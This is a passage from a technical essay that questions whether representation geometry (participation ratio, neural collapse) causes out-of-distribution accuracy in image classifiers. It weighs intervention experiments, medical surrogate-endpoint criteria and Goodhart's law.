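| DenseNet-121 | 10.0 | 676.4 | −75.7 points |

The change in participation ratio correlates with the change in accuracy at −0.94 across 21 measurements. Yadav infers that noise changes geometry, which in turn changes accuracy.

The noise certainly caused the loss of accuracy, but it may not have done so through the participation ratio. Noise also destroys information that the classifier needs:

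noise → higher participation ratio

noise → lost information → lower accuracy

The first arrow is little more than arithmetic. Independent noise with variance σ² adds σ² to each of the d eigenvalues, so

PR = (S + dσ²)² / (Σλᵢ² + 2σ²S + dσ⁴)

where S is the total variance before the noise. For ResNet-18, d is 512, and the result at σ = 0.6 implies that S is about 34. The formula then gives 50 at σ = 0.3 and 158 at σ = 0.5, while Yadav measured about 56 and 166. The participation ratio is therefore mostly a readout of how much noise Yadav added.

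For each dimension added to the participation ratio, accuracy fell by about 0.11 points in DenseNet-121 and about 0.007 in ResNet-18. These drops should be roughly equal if the higher participation ratio itself reduces accuracy. The noise is added at the penultimate layer, after DenseNet's many skip connections, and passes only through the final linear classifier. It therefore can't spread through the skip connections, which is the explanation Yadav suggests for DenseNet's larger drop.

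Adding noise to a trained network's features is a different experiment that could separate the two explanations without further training. A ten-class classifier computes ten weighted sums, so at least 502 of ResNet-18's 512 feature directions have no effect on its scores. Noise confined to those directions would raise the participation ratio into the hundreds and leave every prediction unchanged. Strong, equal noise in the other ten directions would reduce accuracy to chance but leave the participation ratio at about ten, almost the same as before.

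### Removing directions

For the opposite direction of causality, Yadav projected the representations onto their leading principal components. The results for ResNet-18 are:

| Components kept | Participation ratio | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 9.8 | – |
| 16 | 8.8 | −0.02 points |
| 9 | 8.1 | −0.05 points |
| 8 | 7.4 | −3.02 points |
| 7 | 6.5 | −5.18 points |

Yadav describes the projection as "improving geometry" and treats the stable accuracy as confirmation. If better geometry caused better accuracy, accuracy should have risen, but the largest gain in any of the three networks was 0.03 points. This stability shows that accuracy didn't depend on the discarded directions, and we would also see it if the participation ratio had no effect.

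A natural explanation for the sudden drop between nine and eight components is that ten well-separated class averages span nine dimensions, so keeping only eight components must lose some of the separation. Accuracy depends on which directions remain. Removing 2.4 effective dimensions this way lowered accuracy by 3 points, twice as much as adding 219 with noise.

The labels "improve" and "degrade" are also hard to reconcile with Yadav's survey of 52 models, in which a higher participation ratio at the last layer was associated with better accuracy. Both experiments measure accuracy only on in-distribution data, so even if the causal claim were right, they would provide no evidence about accuracy under distribution shift.

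### Changing the geometry during training

Training networks differently is more informative. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) destroyed local class geometry, the tendency of images from the same class to be neighbours. The network still fitted its training data perfectly but no longer generalised. They call class geometry "a causally relevant mechanism for generalization".

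However, the experiment measures geometry by the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on held-out images, which is very close to the outcome, the network's own test error. The network's error can't be lower than the nearest-neighbour error minus the share of images on which the two classifiers disagree. If they still mostly agree after the damage, a large rise in the nearest-neighbour error therefore means a large rise in the network's error. The experiment also uses in-distribution data and extreme damage, so it doesn't show that improving the geometry of an ordinary network would improve its accuracy under distribution shift.

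Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, provide much better evidence. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes neighbouring representations apart:

penalty = −(1/N) Σ log(distance from image n to its nearest neighbour)

The sum in the penalty runs over the N images in a training batch, after every representation is rescaled to length one. Representations in a collapsed class are very close together, so the penalty is large. In the simplest experiment, a VGG17 network was trained on ten ImageNet classes with different penalty weights, and probes were then trained on eight other datasets.

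| Penalty weight | Effective rank | In-distribution error | Average error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,212 | 9.2% | 77.8% |
| 0.1 | 2,964 | 9.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 3,171 | 10.2% | 67.9% |
| 0.6 | 3,761 | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| 1.0 | 4,815 | 12.8% | 65.0% |

Only the penalty weight varied. Error on the other datasets fell by 12.8 points while in-distribution error rose by 3.6, so a general gain in accuracy can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the penalty helps under new-class shift.

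The result is weaker evidence that the higher rank itself lowers the error, since adding a penalty to the training loss can also change other properties of the network. In the last step of the table, the rank rises by more than 1,000 but the error falls by only 0.2 points. The absolute ranks are also hard to interpret, because Harun and colleagues describe a rank of about ten without the penalty in a related experiment on ten classes.

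The effect was smaller with 100 training classes, where a penalty weight of 0.05 reduced the average error from 44.6% to 41.9%. More than half of that reduction came from the Flowers-102 dataset, where error fell by 12 percentage points.

### What else changed?

Besides adding a penalty, the complete method of Harun and colleagues replaces batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the whole training batch, with group normalisation, which treats each image separately. It also standardises the weights and adds a *projector*, two extra fixed-weight layers that encourage collapse just before the classifier. The probes use the representation from before the projector.

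The table compares networks trained on 100 classes. A higher NC1 means less collapse.

| Change | NC1 | Average error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17: penalty weight 0 → 0.05 | 1.31 → 2.18 | 44.6% → 41.9% |
| VGG17: penalty weight 0.05 → 0.1 | 2.18 → 2.86 | 41.9% → 42.6% |
| VGG17: batch → group normalisation | 1.40 → 2.18 | 52.0% → 41.9% |
| VGG17: fixed → trainable projector | 2.18 → 13.95 | 41.9% → 39.4% |
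| ViT-Tiny: standard → complete method | 2.47 → 5.77 | 52.7% → 52.6% |

Less collapse usually goes with lower error here, but the size of the change in NC1 does not reliably predict how much error falls. Changing the normalisation lowers error nearly four times as much as adding the penalty, for a similar change in NC1. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, NC1 more than doubles but the error barely changes. The complete method lowers error by 7.7 points for VGG17 but by only 1.7 for ResNet-18.

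Harun and colleagues trained these networks with AdamW. In the sweep by Chou and colleagues, VGG-19 networks trained with AdamW were less accurate on new classes when they showed less collapse. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the training data and architecture differ, but they suggest that a correlation across hyperparameters may not reliably predict even the direction of an intervention's effect.

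Collapse also helps a network detect images that belong to none of its classes, a benefit that probes don't measure, so Harun and colleagues encourage it in the projector. For VGG17, their complete method cut the share of these images that the network failed to detect from 95% to 65%.

### Penalties tested on noise, corruption and attacks

None of those experiments concerns corrupted images. The closest is *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), which trains ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 with a penalty based on the pixel similarity between images. Across seven seeds, the networks trained with the penalty did better on corrupted images, mainly when the corruption affected fine detail.

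The penalty used ImageNet pictures, so the networks trained with it also had extra training images. The penalty may also have made them rely less on fine detail, which would explain where the benefit appears. The result is better evidence for this particular penalty than for any general rule about geometry.

*On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) instead changes the spectrum, pushing the eigenvalues of the representations towards a 1/n decay, the pattern found in the visual cortex of mice. It tests the networks on white noise and adversarial images. In its single-layer networks, the spectrum reached 1/n faster with batch normalisation. Normalisation can therefore affect the geometry here too, so a fair comparison has to keep it the same across the networks compared.

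In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024), a spectral penalty made a ResNet-18 trained with labels on CIFAR-10 more robust to adversarial attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose. The benefit was limited in self-supervised training, and applying the penalty during fine-tuning could reduce robustness. Robustness to adversarial attacks may not carry over to other shifts, such as fog or a new camera.

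Zhu and colleagues found that decorrelating features improved performance under distribution shift in both image and video classification. Hazratian and colleagues provide no comparable evidence for torsion and curvature, and they describe their method as a selector, not as a way to train robust networks.

### Markers and surrogate endpoints

Chou and colleagues compare their measures to medical biomarkers such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats. Similarly, researchers could use a geometric measure to predict poor accuracy on new classes before they understand what causes it. The comparison is a reasonable defence of using these measures to forecast.

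Chou and colleagues also suggest that geometry could inspire new penalties and rules for stopping training. Medicine has a stricter test for this kind of use than for prediction. A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of the outcome, such as strokes, when they judge a treatment. It must do more than predict the outcome, because the treatment might change the marker without changing the outcome, or affect the outcome in some other way.

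Irregular heartbeats predict sudden death after a heart attack, so drugs that suppress them seemed likely to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets reviewed failures of this kind in 1996 and pointed out that a marker can fail because it isn't on the causal path to the outcome, or because the treatment also acts through other paths.

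Ross Prentice had proposed a formal criterion in 1989. Besides predicting the outcome, a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on it:

P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

In other words, once we know the marker, knowing which treatment produced it should tell us nothing more about the outcome. For a geometric measure, the treatments are ways of training a network and the outcome is OOD accuracy. Two of the VGG17 networks from Harun and colleagues allow a rough check:

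| Training | NC1 | Average error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation, no penalty | 1.31 | 44.6% |
| Batch normalisation, penalty weight 0.05 | 1.40 | 52.0% |

The network with batch normalisation is slightly less collapsed, so it should have lower error, but its error is 7.4 points higher. NC1 therefore fails Prentice's criterion in this comparison, although more seeds would make the evidence firmer. Measures that ignore which point belongs to which city fail even more clearly in Yang and Park's experiment with true and shuffled city coordinates, where OOD accuracy changed greatly but every such measure stayed the same.

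Prentice's criterion is demanding, and few medical markers meet it completely. A measure that captured most of an intervention's effect could still be useful for comparing similar training methods, but researchers would have to show that it does so for each kind of intervention and each kind of distribution shift.

### When the measure becomes the target

Using a measure to choose among ordinary networks is fairly safe if they resemble the networks in which it predicted accuracy. Suppose the measure and OOD accuracy are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8. Of 1,000 networks, the one that scores highest on the measure would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on it and about 2.6 above average in accuracy, which is a little disappointing but still good.

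Training a network to improve the measure is riskier, because training can produce changes that rarely occur on their own. For example, a measure could be the sum of a useful part, which equals OOD accuracy in suitable units, and an irrelevant part. Suppose that among ordinary networks the two parts are independent, with variances of 4 and 1 respectively. The measure then has a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, and each extra unit of the measure predicts 0.8 extra units of accuracy.

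Now suppose that training can raise either part, and that it takes g² units of effort to raise the useful part by g units and h²/10 to raise the irrelevant part by h units. Raising the measure by 11 units takes the least effort when the useful part rises by 1 and the irrelevant part by 10. The old correlation predicts that accuracy will rise by 8.8 units, but it rises by only 1. Economists call this kind of breakdown Goodhart's law.

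Geometric measures have components that are irrelevant to out-of-distribution accuracy and seem easy to change. In the sweep by Chou and colleagues, a higher participation ratio went with better accuracy on new classes in all 16 settings. But Yadav raised ResNet-18's participation ratio more than twentyfold just by adding noise, so selecting for a higher ratio would favor the noisy version. Torsion has a similar problem because it falls sharply when a class almost splits in two. Penalizing torsion could encourage that split without making the network more robust.

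A helpful penalty can be made too strong. When Harun and colleagues doubled the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.1, collapse weakened further, but the average error on other datasets rose by 0.8 points. The increase is small and could be chance. Still, someone who tracked only NC1 would have considered the change an improvement, so anyone who trains on a geometric measure still has to test accuracy on shifted data.
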